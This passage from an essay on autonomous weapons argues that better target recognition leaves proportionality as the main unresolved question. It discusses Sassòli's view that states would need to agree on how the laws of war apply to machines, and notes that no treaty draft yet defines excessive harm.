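Better recognition would also change which problem matters most. In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes, ten hit the wrong building and kill ten civilians each, while the other 90 hit the right target and kill one bystander each. Mistaken targets cause 100 of the 190 deaths. If engineers improve recognition until only one strike goes wrong, total deaths fall to 109, but 99 of them now occur around correctly chosen targets. Almost all the remaining harm then raises the question of proportionality, which better recognition does not address.

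The designers of a ship's missile defences can therefore reasonably spend nearly all their effort on distinction. If the designers of a loitering munition that hunts vehicles around a town did the same, they would leave the most frequent question, whether a strike is proportionate, to a commander who may be hours away from the strike or to a numerical limit that nobody has defended in public.

Sassòli was more hopeful. He had seen people commit so many violations of the law in real wars that his first reaction to autonomous weapons was hope rather than scepticism. He thought it more reasonable to expect compliance from someone designing a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield. But he also thought that states would first have to agree on how to interpret certain rules for machines, which precautions are feasible, and how to compare a machine's performance with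 a person's. That fits his suggestion, quoted by Zając, that the weapons might push states into such an agreement.

His argument rests partly on the claim that targeting decisions require no subjective value judgements beyond a machine's ability. The disagreement among academics and officers counts against this claim, at least on how much harm is excessive. States could still agree on a convention without believing it was the only correct answer, as they do with speed limits.

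So far they have not. Sassòli wrote in 2014, the year the treaty talks began, and the December 2025 draft did not contain the word "excessive". One reason may be that only the army that uses a program has to give it a number. A defence ministry can choose a limit, load it into a weapon and classify the mission file without telling another government. Allies who share such weapons would have more reason to compare limits, because one country's limit might block a strike that another's would allow. They could keep any agreement secret too, just as they can the limits.
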